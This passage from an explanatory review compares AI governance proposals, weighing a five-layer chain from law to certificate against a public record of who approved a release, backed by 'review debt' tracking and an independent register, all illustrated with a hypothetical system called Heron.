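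The five layers form a chain, so adding another does not provide backup the way adding an independent tester does. If each of the four handovers, starting with law to standard, preserved 90% of what reached it, the certificate would cover only about 66% of what the law was meant to achieve (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). An error in the standard would also affect every system certified under it. India's fairness standard, which Agarwal and Nene present as a model, applies only to systems that learn from labelled data in tables, so a certificate based on it would not be evidence about Heron.

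In the two case studies, Agarwal and Nene sort existing documents, which shows that the framework can help someone find a missing standard. They did not take a real system from a legal requirement through to a certificate, or test whether certified systems cause less harm, so the handovers and the final certificate remain untested. Small companies might also struggle with the cost, so Agarwal and Nene suggest subsidised certification and shared testing tools.

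### A public record of who decided

Rosenbacke and colleagues start with the people who make decisions. Before releasing Heron, its developer would record who made the decision, who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. Later, the developer would add what happened. An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary naming the person responsible but not the objectors, so that a junior engineer could object without risking her career.

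The developer would also publish a map of who can stop a release and who can overrule them. For each model, it would report how long the model took to build and how long independent reviewers needed to check it. Suppose Heron's developer finishes a model every 60 days and its reviewers need 90 days for each. After 360 days, the developer has built six models. The reviewers, who check one model at a time and could not start until day 60, have finished three. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a backlog "review debt". They want each developer to say in advance which checks it will complete before taking the next major step.

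A small independent body would keep a public register of which companies had answered questions about who could stop them. A proper answer would need a named person, a date, a number that others could measure, and a way of stopping that someone had used or tested. A company could also admit that it had never stopped anything. The body would have five to seven members, with no seats for the companies it judged, and would update its judgements every six months. No contributor could supply more than 20% of its money, so it would need at least five contributors. The body would close if no developer or investment fund took part within two years.

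A developer could publish its records next week without a new law or its rivals' agreement, and without revealing how its models work, which is an advantage over the other two designs. But until a supervisor exists, the developer would time its own building and review periods. It could start counting the building period late or define the review so narrowly that it finished early. Answers in the register would also be checked only for completeness, so a company could name a responsible person, describe a stop procedure it had tested and still release a dangerous model.

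The independent body does not exist, and nobody has tested whether customers and investors would act on its register. If they ignored it, the first developer to publish would take on the burden of publishing and gain nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older examples of similar rules, from football referees to nuclear launch keys, but they warn that these are illustrations and not evidence that the idea will work for AI. Three of the four also disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way.

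The line about who supplied the evidence could be the most useful part of the record, because it could show before the release if the developer, the auditor and the government laboratory had all relied on the same hacking test. But under the proposal the evidence stays with the supervisor, so the public might see three approvals and count them as three separate checks.
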